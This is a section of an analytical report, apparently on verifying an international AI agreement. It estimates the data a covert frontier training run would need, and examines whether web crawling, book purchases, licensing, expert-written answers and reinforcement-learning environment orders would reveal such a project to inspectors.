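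Even so, 71 trillion is better read as an upper bound on what a covert project would need, because the project would also need its chips for many other things. Developers train trial models to compare data mixtures, and they restart runs that go wrong. DeepSeek's engineers repeatedly ran into instability while training DeepSeek-V4 and had to roll the model back. Post-training also takes computation, and a covert project could not rent extra chips for it. All of this leaves less computation for the main pretraining run, and repeating text further reduces the amount the project must gather.

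DeepSeek judged V4-Pro's reasoning to be three to six months behind the best closed models. It trained the model on 33 trillion tokens with about 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the computation the covert project is assumed to have. A project with far more computation could train a model with many more active parameters on the same amount of text. By the Chinchilla rule this would be an inefficient use of chips, but a project with few safe ways to collect text might prefer it.

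The sparse models' developers used several times as many tokens as the rule gives. A covert project that kept V4-Pro's ratio at 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use more than 400 trillion tokens, which is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of all public text. No developer could do that without repeating or generating text, so a sparse run of that size would need more active parameters instead. The 71 trillion figure is therefore an upper limit on the tokens the project needs, though the project might use more if text were easy to get.

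A covert frontier model would thus plausibly need 20 trillion to 40 trillion tokens, with 71 trillion as a ceiling under the scenario's assumptions. That range is inferred from the published runs and could be too high or too low, particularly since the makers of the strongest models keep their corpora secret. Premise 1 holds anywhere in the range, as long as the project trains from scratch. A project that starts from an existing model needs much less data. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a coding model made by continuing to train Kimi K2.5.

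### Different kinds of data

The total includes very different kinds of data. In Llama 3's corpus, about 50 percent of the tokens were general text, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code, and 8 percent text in other languages. General text is the largest part but the easiest to replace, because if one website blocks a crawler, others cover similar subjects. Developers put much of their effort into choosing among the pages they have. GLM-5's developers, for example, trained a classifier on Wikipedia entries and model-labeled examples to find pages with useful knowledge among those their other filters had rated as mediocre.

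There is less code, and most public code is on a handful of hosting platforms. Code goes out of date as programmers change their tools. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia added 173 billion tokens of new code from GitHub, the largest of these platforms, and this was less than 1 percent of its total. GLM-5's developers collected new copies from the main platforms and increased their stock of distinct code tokens by 28 percent. A project with an old corpus could update its code with a fairly small collection, but it would have to get it from platforms that can see who is downloading.

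Specialist material includes books, scientific papers, court decisions and technical manuals. DeepSeek prioritized long documents such as scientific papers and technical reports. Small amounts of specialist data can have a large effect. Nvidia trained a partly trained smaller model on another 100 billion tokens, once with a set of legal data included and once without, and tested both versions on more than a hundred legal tasks. Average accuracy was 74.7 percent with the legal data and 64.6 percent without it. The 100 billion tokens, only some of which were legal data, equal half a percent of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining. Nvidia built the legal set from public regulations, court records and contracts, partly with the help of another model. In a field where the best sources are behind paywalls, a project would have to license or steal equally good material.

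Human demonstrations are answers that people write for the model to imitate. For this kind of data, the number of people writing matters much more to an inspector than the number of tokens. If a project commissioned 100,000 worked answers of 1,000 tokens each, they would total 100 million tokens, about three millionths of DeepSeek's corpus. But if each answer took an expert half an hour, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working full time for a year.

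Reinforcement-learning environments are simulated tasks with automatic scoring, such as a broken program with tests that show whether the model has fixed it. Developers count them in tasks rather than tokens. GLM-5's developers trained it first on reasoning problems, then on tasks that require many steps and software tools, and finally on general tasks. Nvidia used environments for reasoning, coding, safety and conversation, among others, and released environments publicly with its model. Building a good environment is closer to writing software than to collecting text, since someone has to write the task, set up the simulated computer and make sure the model can't get a high score without doing the work. A covert project that moved more of its computation into reinforcement learning would need a smaller corpus but more of these tasks, and more engineers to write them unless it could reuse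 public ones or have models build them.

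## Crawler traffic

Nvidia took nearly half of Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining text from web crawls, and a covert project that built its own corpus would probably rely on the web about as much. Crawling involves more outside parties than any other part of data preparation, because every page comes from somebody else's server. Premise 2, that gathering tokens leaves traces outside the project, should therefore be strongest for crawling. Premise 3 is harder to satisfy, since many companies crawl the web for ordinary reasons.

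### How a crawl works and who sees it

A crawler starts with a list of web addresses. It takes one and requests the page from the server that holds it. It saves the reply, picks out the links, adds any new addresses to the list and moves on to the next. A large crawl runs on many machines and usually limits how often it contacts any one site, because too many requests can slow or crash a small server.

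Every web request carries an IP address, which tells the server where to send the reply, and a User-Agent header, a line of text naming the program that sent the request. OpenAI's training crawler, for example, sends the name GPTBot. The web's protocols do not verify this name, so a program can send any name, including that of an ordinary browser.

Many sites also have a file called robots.txt, in which the owner lists the crawlers that may read the site and the pages they should avoid. Compliance is voluntary. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found such a file on 55.6 percent of the million most visited websites, and 10.6 percent of the sites barred GPTBot entirely.

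A site's owner and the company that hosts the site can see each request in the server's log. Many owners also pay a firm such as Cloudflare to carry traffic between visitors and the site, block attacks and serve stored copies of pages. More than 20 percent of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on*, a 2026 company post by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear. A site owner sees only a crawler's requests to that site, whereas Cloudflare can see the same crawler at millions of sites. To watch for crawls, a verification authority would need the help of Cloudflare and its competitors, which are private companies with no obligations under the agreement.

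### The size of the footprint

Suppose a project needs 41 trillion tokens, about the top of the plausible range for a covert frontier model. As a first guess, assume that one in ten fetched pages survives filtering and that each surviving page holds 1,000 tokens. The crawler then has to fetch 410 billion pages, or 13,000 a second for a year.

Published figures can replace these guesses, which imply 100 tokens per page fetched. FineWeb yielded about 58. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti put two FineWeb releases at more than 170 billion tokens each, from crawls of billions of pages, which is consistent with that yield. If the project resembled Nvidia's, only 46 percent of its text would come from the web. Sites also turn away many requests. *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (Elbeyoglu, 2026), an analysis of Cloudflare's data by the head of a search-marketing company, found that sites delivered a page for 71.6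 percent of AI crawlers' requests in July 2026 and 57.7 percent in October.

| Assumptions for 41 trillion tokens | Requests | Per second for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per page, all text from the web | 410 billion | 13,000 |
| 58 tokens per page, all text from the web | 707 billion | 22,000 |
| 58 tokens per page, 46% of text from the web | 325 billion | 10,000 |
| As above, with 71.6% of requests successful | 454 billion | 14,000 |
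| As above, with 57.7% of requests successful | 564 billion | 18,000 |

The first estimate is about right because its errors mostly cancel. A project that collected everything in three months would send requests four times as fast as one that took a year.

Cloudflare handles an average of more than 81 million requests a second, according to *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025). If a fifth of the covert crawl passed through its network, that would be at most 3,600 requests a second, or one in every 22,500. This ratio understates the crawl's share of page requests, because the 81 million include images, scripts and other files that browsers load along with a page. If one request in ten were for a page (an assumption, since Belson gives no figure), the crawl would make up about 0.04 percent of page requests.

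Ordinary variation is much larger than that. In 2025, AI crawlers other than Google's made between 2.4 percent (in April) and 6.4 percent (in June) of page requests to Cloudflare's customers. On the same assumption, that difference was about ninety times the size of the covert crawl. An analyst who watched only total traffic would not notice the crawl.

A crawl of this size would still stand out among individual crawlers if all its requests carried one name. It would be about 1 percent as large as Google's crawler, Googlebot, the busiest on the network. According to Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Report*, Googlebot crawled 200 times as many pages as PerplexityBot, the crawler of the AI search company Perplexity. The covert crawl would thus be roughly twice the size of PerplexityBot's.

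Website owners would be much less likely to notice. The largest estimate in the table, spread evenly over 30 million sites, comes to about fifty requests per site per day. Real crawls are uneven, and a site with millions of pages of good text would receive far more. The owners of large archives, forums and code platforms are therefore best placed to notice.

### Who crawls now

Cloudflare's Radar service publishes statistics on crawlers. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) compares the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The shares below are of requests from AI crawlers, including search crawlers whose operators also use the pages for AI.

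| Crawler | Operator | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | Google | 41.9% | 23.8% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 10.3% | 13.2% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| Bingbot | Microsoft | 11.9% | 7.9% |
| Applebot | Apple | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 3.0% | 4.1% |
| All others | | 3.9% | 15.6% |

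Crawlers outside the eight largest quadrupled their share in a year. One of them, ShapBot, belongs to Parallel, a company that indexes web pages for other companies' software. Elbeyoglu found no measurable traffic from it in February 2026, but by October it made 4.3 percent of AI crawlers' requests. Sites granted 85 percent of its requests, probably because few had written a rule to block it yet. The sudden appearance of a large new crawler is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual.

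Cloudflare also sorts crawlers by purpose. Training crawlers gather text for models, search crawlers build an index, and user-request crawlers fetch a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. Mixed crawlers, such as Googlebot, serve both search and training.

| Purpose | July–September 2025 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 40.8% | 47.6% |
| Mixed | 55.6% | 38.9% |
| Search | 1.3% | 8.3% |
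| User request | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Undeclared | 0.5% | 1.6% |

These categories depend largely on what operators say about their own crawlers, and TechnologyChecker found that Cloudflare relabeled the series twice in three months. Search's share of AI crawling in August 2026 fell from 16.5 percent to 8.4 percent between two readings because Cloudflare had moved the difference into training. If a company with one of the widest views of the web reclassifies crawlers that announce themselves, inspectors can't expect to infer a hidden crawler's purpose from its traffic.

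Many bulk crawlers have nothing to do with AI models. In 2025, bots that help companies rank higher in search results made more than 13 percent of the requests from crawlers whose operators Cloudflare had confirmed. Other crawlers compare prices, check advertisements or archive pages.

### Pages crawled per visitor

A search engine crawls pages so that it can send people to them. A training crawler has no reason to send anyone. Cloudflare measures the difference with a crawl-to-refer ratio, the number of pages that a company's crawlers request divided by the number of page visits that arrive through links on its services. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) gives these ratios:

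| Company | January 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,066 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 |
| Microsoft | 39 | 41 |
| Yandex | 16 | 21 |
| Google | 4 | 5 |
| ByteDance | 18 | 0.9 |
| Baidu | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| DuckDuckGo | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In July, all three AI companies had ratios above 190, and every established search engine had a ratio below 50. If an operator claimed to run a popular search engine but its crawler had a ratio of 10,000, inspectors would have good reason to doubt the claim.

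A low ratio is much less informative. Google uses the pages Googlebot collects for both search and AI training, and its ratio stays low because its search engine sends sites so many visitors. ByteDance, which runs the training crawler Bytespider, had a ratio below 1 in July 2025, probably because it also owns TikTok, whose users follow links to other sites. The ratio compares all of a company's crawling with all the visitors it sends to sites, so a large consumer business can keep the ratio low even if the company does a great deal of training.

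A high ratio can also have innocent causes. A new search engine crawls the web before it has any users. Parallel sells its index to other companies' software, so it may send few people to the sites it crawls. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a proposal for signed agreements between websites and crawlers, points out that visits from phone apps often arrive without a record of where they came from, which inflates the ratio. It adds that Cloudflare sells tools for blocking crawlers, so it has a commercial interest in the measure.

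The ratio can also change quickly. Anthropic's was 11,122 in May 2026, according to TechnologyChecker (2026). Chowdhury puts it at about 4,600 in late June and below 2,000 in July, as the company divided its crawling among separate programs. Such a large fall in two months probably reflects how Cloudflare counted the traffic more than how much text Anthropic took for training.

Inspectors can therefore use the ratio to challenge an operator's claim that it runs a busy public search engine, but not to find a covert crawl. They can calculate the ratio only when they already know which company the crawler belongs to.

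### Crawlers without a name

Most crawlers named in Cloudflare's statistics identify themselves. To recognize crawlers that don't, website owners and security firms combine evidence from the IP address and its network, the order and speed of the requests, and technical details of how the program sets up an encrypted connection. A program that sends a browser's name but connects in a way no browser does is probably not a browser.

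Such signals are better at showing that a visitor is a machine than at showing who operates it. Elbeyoglu found an example in the 2026 data. From the week of 21 September, the figures for six countries on four continents, including Germany, Japan and Brazil, moved almost identically, with similar shares for each crawler and similarly high refusal rates. He concluded that a single large source of traffic had probably dominated the data for all six countries. An outsider could notice the anomaly in public statistics but could not tell who was behind it.

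Crawlers can also give false names, which makes their traffic harder to attribute. In October 2026, 91.7 percent of AI crawlers' requests in Turkey carried Googlebot's name, yet sites there refused 58.3 percent of all AI crawlers' requests. Worldwide, sites refuse only 3.7 percent of Googlebot's requests. Elbeyoglu suggests that either impostors were using the name or a few large Turkish sites were refusing Googlebot by mistake.

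Companies with lawful businesses also crawl without identifying themselves. In August 2025, Cloudflare reported that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had barred its declared crawler. Chowdhury treats the report as disputed but says it exposes the weakness of robots.txt, which works only if a crawler identifies itself accurately.

*Your site, your rules*, a Cloudflare post (Lee and Becker, July 2026), describes a commercial motive for such behavior. Sites admit the large search companies because they want to appear in search results, and those companies can reuse the pages for AI. New competitors that sites block have a reason to be evasive. Since September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training-data crawlers from pages with advertisements on sites new to its network, which may strengthen that motive. Because a crawler may have commercial reasons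 to hide, an anonymous crawl is poor evidence of covert training, just as Iraq's secrecy about its aluminum tubes was poor evidence of a bomb.

### Canary tokens

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify the crawlers that collect text for a chatbot. The researchers built 20 websites, each with a template containing ten blanks, such as a person's home town and favorite food. The server filled the blanks with a different combination of values (the canary tokens) for every crawler, and recorded which crawler received which. The researchers then asked 18 commercial chatbots about the sites. If one crawler had read that Alice came from New York and another that she came from Los Angeles, a chatbot that answered "Los Angeles" had probably used text collected by the second crawler.

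A single match could be a lucky guess, so the method relies on several. If each blank had fifty possible values, a chatbot guessing at random would get three right about once in 125,000 attempts. This evidence can have a very high likelihood ratio, and the method works whatever name the crawler uses.

Seiden and colleagues identified crawlers that the companies had not disclosed. Many chatbots fetched pages under the names of ordinary browsers, and some changed names repeatedly. Chatbots also often returned text that the server had given only to search engines' crawlers, which indicates that the chatbots' makers were getting pages from a search company. Some of the text came from stored copies, so once someone had indexed a page, blocking a crawler or even taking the site offline did little to keep its text from chatbots.

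The method has two limits as a test for covert training. It requires asking the model questions, and a secret model has no public chat window. It also tracks text that a chatbot looks up while answering, rather than text from pretraining. Pretraining text is much harder to recover, because a model that has seen a passage once among trillions of tokens will rarely repeat it exactly.

Canary tokens might be more useful to inspectors who gain access to an operator's storage. If enough websites gave each visitor unique markers and kept records of them, inspectors could search a corpus for the markers and learn which crawler collected the text and when. That could show whether the operator gathered its data before or after the agreement, though not what the data was for. This would extend the method, which Seiden and colleagues tested only on chatbots.

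### Signed requests

Cryptographic signatures can establish more directly who runs a crawler. Under a system called Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes a public key on its own website and signs each request with the matching private key. The server that receives the request checks the signature against the public key. An impostor can't pass as Googlebot because it can't produce a valid signature without the private key. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, adopted the design as a working document on 1 September 2026.

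A signature shows who operates a crawler, but not what the operator intends to do with the pages. Chowdhury proposes that the crawler also sign a statement of purpose, but he notes that this shows only who made the statement. A company that signed a request "for search" could still train on the page. A website can refuse to serve crawlers that don't sign, but it cannot make them sign.

Signatures could reduce the traffic that inspectors have to consider, but at present only slightly. PPC Land reports that in 2025, people made 43.5 percent of page requests on Cloudflare's network and bots unrelated to AI made 47.9 percent. If Googlebot and every known AI crawler signed their requests, about 91 percent of page requests would still be unsigned. An unsigned crawl would stand out only if signing became normal for all automated traffic.

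An agreement could require every declared operator of AI chips to sign all of its crawlers' requests. If inspectors traced an unsigned crawl to such an operator, the crawl would then be a violation, whatever the text was for. The draft treaty contains no such rule, and even with one, inspectors would still have to trace the crawl.

### Live fetching by AI services

Chatbots increasingly search the web while answering questions. Belson reports that crawling to answer users' questions grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. Together, search and user-request crawlers made 11.9 percent of AI crawlers' requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3.1 percent a year earlier.

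In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) studied this traffic between September and November 2026. They put pages with unique codes on their own servers, asked AI services about them and compared the answers with the server logs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems typically sent one request per question under a recognizable name. The system from xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sent a median of six per question under a browser's name, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks. To a website owner, this looks much like a crawler trying to avoid notice, although its purpose is to answer a customer's question.

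Live fetching could account for all the traffic of a covert crawl if the service has enough users. The largest estimate above, 564 billion requests a year, comes to about 1.5 billion a day. A chatbot with 100 million daily users would generate that many if each user asked three questions a day that needed the web and the service fetched five pages for each question. A service with a million daily users would have to fetch 1,500 pages per user per day, which is implausible. Inspectors who know how many people use a service can therefore judge roughly whether live fetching explains its traffic. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse stored pages for several users, which should reduce the number of requests they need.

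The timing of requests also helps distinguish training crawlers from programs that fetch pages for users. Cloudflare found that requests from ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, rise and fall every day, while training crawlers show no clear cycle. Belson also found a weekly pattern and a drop from June to August, when many students are on vacation. The pages requested also differ. People tend to ask about the same popular pages, while AI crawlers favor pages that people rarely read, according to a Wikimedia report that Chen and colleagues cite. A supposed chatbot service that requested obscure pages at a steady rate all night, and rarely requested the same page twice, would look more like a training crawler.

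These tests distinguish two kinds of traffic, but a service may also keep the pages it fetches for users and train on them later. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti raise a version of this problem, in which a site blocks OpenAI's training crawler but admits ChatGPT-User, and its text could still reach a training corpus through users' conversations. The requests would look the same either way, so to rule this out inspectors would have to check how long the service keeps the pages and where the copies go.

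### The crawl under each cover story

A large crawl is strongest as evidence against the claim that the chips do scientific computing. Suppose that one innocent computing center in 200 had a reason to run such a crawl, perhaps because the same institution ran a web archive, and that inspectors could trace such a crawl to the operator in 30 percent of covert runs. The likelihood ratio would be 60, enough to raise a 2 percent suspicion to 55 percent. These figures are illustrative, and 30 percent is probably too high, since a project that takes its web text from an existing archive doesn't need to crawl.

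If an operator claims to serve an existing chatbot, the same crawl is weak evidence of training when the chatbot has many users and searches the web. The evidence would be stronger if the service had few users, had no search feature, or fetched pages in a pattern that didn't match its customers' daily activity. Crawler traffic would have been more useful evidence a few years ago, before live fetching grew, because an inference service then had little reason to request pages in bulk.

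If the operator says that it trains small permitted models, finding the crawl adds almost no evidence of covert frontier training. Comparing the crawl's size with the corpora of the reported runs would help little, because developers' filters differ in strictness by a factor of fifteen or more. The operator could explain a surplus of pages by saying that it discarded most of them.

A search engine or web archive has to crawl, so crawling is no evidence against a company's claim to run one. The crawl-to-refer ratio can help test a supposed search engine, because it is hard to explain why one that has run for years would send almost nobody to the sites it crawls. But the search company may be genuine and have no part in the covert run beyond supplying the text. Seiden and colleagues found that chatbots often return pages that only a search engine's crawler had read, so the company that collects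 text is often not the one that uses it. If a covert project got its web text this way, the supplier's ordinary business would fully explain the crawl, and the only trace leading from the crawl to the project would be the project's dealings with the supplier.

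## Data bought, licensed or made to order

A website's owner learns little about who sent a crawler, but a data seller learns more about the buyer because they have to agree on a price, deliver the data and settle the bill. Premise 2, that gathering tokens leaves traces, therefore looks stronger for purchases. The trace usually includes a name, although it may be a middleman's. Premise 3 depends on what the buyer ordered, because some kinds of data have many uses and others have almost none besides training a model.

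### Licenses for news, forums and specialist data

Owners of large archives now sell access to AI companies. Before going public in 2024, the discussion site Reddit disclosed data-licensing contracts worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years. In 2025, the New York Times agreed to license its articles to Amazon, reportedly for $20 million to $25 million a year. The American academic publisher Wiley reported about $40 million in AI licensing revenue for its 2025 fiscal year. A listed company can't easily hide a sale of this size because its investors expect it to account for new revenue, but a small private seller usually has no duty to do so.

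A license identifies the buyer and the archive and sets out what the buyer may do with the text. An operator that just serves an existing chatbot has more use for the right to quote articles to users than for the right to train models on them. But one contract can grant both rights, as Amazon's deal with the Times does. An operator that trains in secret doesn't need to ask for training rights, so a contract without them doesn't rule out secret training.

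The subject of a specialist dataset, such as chemistry papers or court records, is stronger evidence than its wording. A protein laboratory has good reason to license chemistry journals but little reason to license a law publisher's commentaries, even if they cost far less.

### Project Panama

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, carried out one of the best-documented secret purchases of training data. *Inside an AI Start-Up's Plan to Scan and Dispose of Millions* (Price, 2026) quotes the Washington Post's account that in early 2024 executives expanded an effort, code-named Project Panama, to scan every book in the world and destroy the copies in the process. Their planning document included the sentence "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this."

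Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, a Google executive who had helped create Google Books, a project to scan whole libraries. Staff considered buying from used bookstores and public libraries. According to notes from a March 2024 meeting, the Strand, a large New York bookstore, was interested, though the Strand says it never sold Anthropic any books. Anthropic eventually bought millions of books, often in batches of tens of thousands, from sellers including Better World Books and the British retailer World of Books. Within about a year it had spent tens of millions of dollars. According to Landymore's *Anthropic Knew the Public Would Be Disgusted*, a hydraulic machine cut off the books' spines, high-speed scanners copied the loose pages, and a recycling company took away the remains.

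Booksellers and a recycling company had handled parts of the project, but the public learned of the scanning in the summer of 2025 from a copyright lawsuit that authors had brought against Anthropic. A federal judge ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to copyright. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the part of the case about the millions of books it had downloaded from pirate websites. In January 2026, about two years after the project began, a judge unsealed many more documents, including the plan with its request for secrecy.

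Premise 2 held in this case, since the purchases left traces with several outside firms, but those firms could learn very little from them. A company that trades used books in bulk has no reason to find an order for 20,000 of them suspicious, and placing the order was legal. Anthropic's wish for secrecy is also poor evidence of anything forbidden, since Landymore attributes it to fear of how destroying books would look.

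Five million books hold about 500 billion tokens, assuming a typical book has 75,000 words, or about 100,000 tokens. That is only about 1.5 percent of the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to train its largest 2026 model. Developers want books for their quality, and Landymore quotes an Anthropic co-founder who hoped they would teach models "how to write well." A covert project could give up some of that quality and buy no books, so finding no purchases would hardly lower an inspector's suspicion.

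### What Meta's staff wrote

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over the books it had used to train its Llama models. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), an official summary of the case, Meta tried to license books from publishers but gave up when this proved harder than it had expected. It also downloaded books from "shadow libraries," websites that give away copyrighted works, over a network in which users copy pieces of files from one another. beSpacific, a blog on law and technology, reproduces a news report on the quantities. The authors' lawyers counted at least 81.7 terabytes through one site, on top of 80.6 terabytes that Meta had taken earlier. (Book files contain page images and layout as well as text, so the number of tokens is much smaller than these figures suggest.)

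A download from a pirate library has no seller, contract or invoice. The clearest evidence of Meta's downloads came from its own staff. One engineer wrote in 2023 that "torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right." Another employee warned that press reports about pirated data could weaken the company's position with regulators. PetaPixel's *Meta Discussed Using Copyrighted Content for AI Training Purposes, Lawsuit Reveals* (2025) covers further messages in which people working on Llama debated the ethics of the downloads. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey plaintiffs file unredacted version of brief for summary judgment against Meta* (2025) records that the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a largely unredacted version of their main brief in March 2025, on the judge's orders. The messages were already public when he ruled for Meta on fair use three months later.

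Messages like these are much better evidence than a purchase, because staff state the purpose in them. An operator that really runs weather simulations is very unlikely to employ people who discuss which books to train on, so the likelihood ratio would be very high. But two cases are weak evidence of how often such messages survive, because companies whose staff wrote nothing down, or deleted what they wrote, would never appear among the examples.

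Both disclosures also depended on American civil courts. Authors with a financial interest had to learn enough to sue, the courts had to be able to make the companies hand over internal documents, and a judge had to let the public see them. A secret state project might never face such a suit. Its government could classify the documents, and the authors might have no court that would hear their case. Even in these cases, the messages and plans took about two years to become public, while a covert training run might take a hundred days or less.

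### Unexplained orders for books

If there is no lawsuit, an inspector might have only what a seller noticed. Sataua (2026), in *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies*, describes an email that Pieter de Vries, who deals in old and rare books in Haarlem, received in the summer of 2026. The sender gave her name as Natalia and her company's as 2077AI. She wanted quotes for a "fairly large order," with shipping costs to China, and attached a spreadsheet of 3,001 titles. Most were academic books from 2020 and 2021, on subjects from business and engineering to medicine. The email did not mention AI or explain what the books were for.

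De Vries took it for spam and stopped reading after a few lines. He learned of the connection to AI weeks later, when a Dutch journalist called him. Several other Dutch dealers had received the same request and also ignored it.

The email suggested that the buyer was not a collector, since the list had no theme, and that the sender had not chosen the shops carefully, since de Vries rarely gets an email order for more than one book. The company's name suggested that it worked in AI. A new university library might want a similar list, but would more likely go to an academic distributor than to a dealer in antique books. The email did not show whether 2077AI wanted the books for itself or for a client, whether anyone would train a model on them, or how large that model would be. Sataua asked the company about its purpose and got no reply. By the estimate above, the whole list is about 300 million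 tokens, or one hundred-thousandth of DeepSeek's corpus. A developer of small, permitted models could want it as much as a covert project could.

Such requests would be more informative if someone collected them. A single strange email looks like a scam, but the same email in a dozen inboxes shows that somebody is buying systematically. *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine* (Hyland, 2026) reports that two Irish booksellers also received mysterious bulk orders, for books on subjects ranging from farm tools in eighteenth-century Africa to marriage lawsuits in medieval England. Like the drums of growth medium in Iraq, the mixture is suggestive because ordinary customers don't buy that way, though some innocent buyers might. Some press reports named Zoom Books, a Canadian company, as the source of similar orders in Germany and Switzerland. The company replied that it was recycling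 and reselling books as usual. Anthropic told The Next Web, a technology news site, that it had never bought from Zoom Books.

Reporters have traced one anonymous order to its buyer. In a passage that Willison quotes, 404 Media's *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* describes a bookseller who received an order for about 1,000 books through Biblio, an online marketplace, and agreed to hide an Apple tracking tag in one of them. The tag ended up at an Amazon building in Las Vegas. Amazon employees had written online that their work there consisted of receiving books, cutting off the spines and scanning the pages. Amazon told GeekWire that it buys books to develop and improve its products, but would not confirm that it wanted the text for AI.

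The tag showed where the books went, and the workers' accounts showed what happened to them there. Neither identified the model the text was for, and tagging works only for physical goods. The closest equivalent for a digital dataset is the canary token, which *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses as a way to check whether a developer trained on a dataset. The seller would have to put a different token in each customer's copy, and inspectors would again need access to the operator's storage or model to find it.

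### Answers written by experts

Companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing recruit many of the people who write and rate answers. Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023, hires doctors, lawyers, bankers and engineers. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $100 million to $500 million in the six months to September 2025.

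Orders for custom data are harder to explain innocently than purchases of bulk text. A buyer could use an archive of news articles for a search engine, market forecasting or historical research. Ten thousand answers by lawyers to invented legal questions, each with scoring instructions, have hardly any use except to train or test a model. The buyer also has to tell the supplier what a good answer looks like, and those instructions, unlike a contract for a text archive, show which skills the model is supposed to gain.

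In March 2026, hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software package that connects programs to AI services, affecting thousands of companies, including Mercor. The attack showed how much data a supplier like Mercor holds. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that a gang called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes. The gang posted samples that appeared to include internal chat messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The stolen data reportedly contained 939 gigabytes of source code and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. It may also have included the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people, but that figure covers customers and former contractors, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of Mercor's workforce.

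Reports that the hackers obtained datasets and details of secret projects from Mercor's clients are unconfirmed, according to Nolan. Meta nonetheless stopped its work with Mercor, and OpenAI opened an investigation. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Some of the plaintiffs allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and passed the data to clients, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors data handling*. Mercor disputes the claims. If the monitoring claims are true, Mercor may hold a detailed record of what each contractor was asked to write, and for which client.

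A verification authority could ask suppliers for these records instead of relying on hackers. One supplier may serve several rival developers, so inspectors could learn what ordinary orders look like from a handful of companies. A covert order might still be small enough to escape notice. By the earlier estimate, commissioning 100,000 expert answers would take about 50,000 hours of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $5 million, or about 1 percent of Mercor's 2025 annualized revenue. The supplier would notice an unusual subject or an unknown client sooner than the size of the order.

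### Reinforcement-learning environments

Some suppliers sell ready-made environments, such as a copy of a rental website where the model has to find the cheapest apartment. For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. Contracts often run to six or seven figures per quarter. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, a copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack, an office messaging program, can cost around $300,000.

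Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend in total. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. In *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, the investment firm Wing VC estimated that Anthropic, which it took to be the largest buyer, was spending tens of millions a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected this to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. The two figures cover somewhat different things, but they probably differ by several hundred million dollars. Inspectors will have trouble recognizing an abnormal order until they know how much companies normally spend.

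A facility that claims to run weather simulations would find it very hard to explain an order for a copy of Slack. The operator could say it wants to test existing models, since some customers buy such environments for that purpose. But an employee of one startup told Barber and Denain that requests for training outnumber requests for testing by ten or twenty to one. On that estimate, 5 to 9 percent of orders are for testing, so the explanation is possible but unlikely to be true of any particular order.

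The size of an order for tasks can also be evidence, though the size of an order for text rarely is. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each task during training. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and runs at 35 percent of its top speed, $2,400 buys about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. At that rate, the draft treaty's cap of 10²³ FLOP on further training of an old model would allow about 83 tasks. An order for 10,000 tasks would imply about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twelve times the treaty's limit for any run, though the order itself would cost only $2 million to $20 million.

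This resembles the comparison that exposed Iraq's growth medium. Tasks even get used up to some extent, since one interviewee said that a developer might drop a task once its model succeeds about 70 percent of the time. No one appears to have proposed such a test for AI, and it would be approximate at best. The $2,400 estimate probably reflects large models. Small models use much less computation per task, so an operator training them could use many more tasks within the limit. Inspectors would need figures from the declared runs of comparable models before they could call an order excessive.

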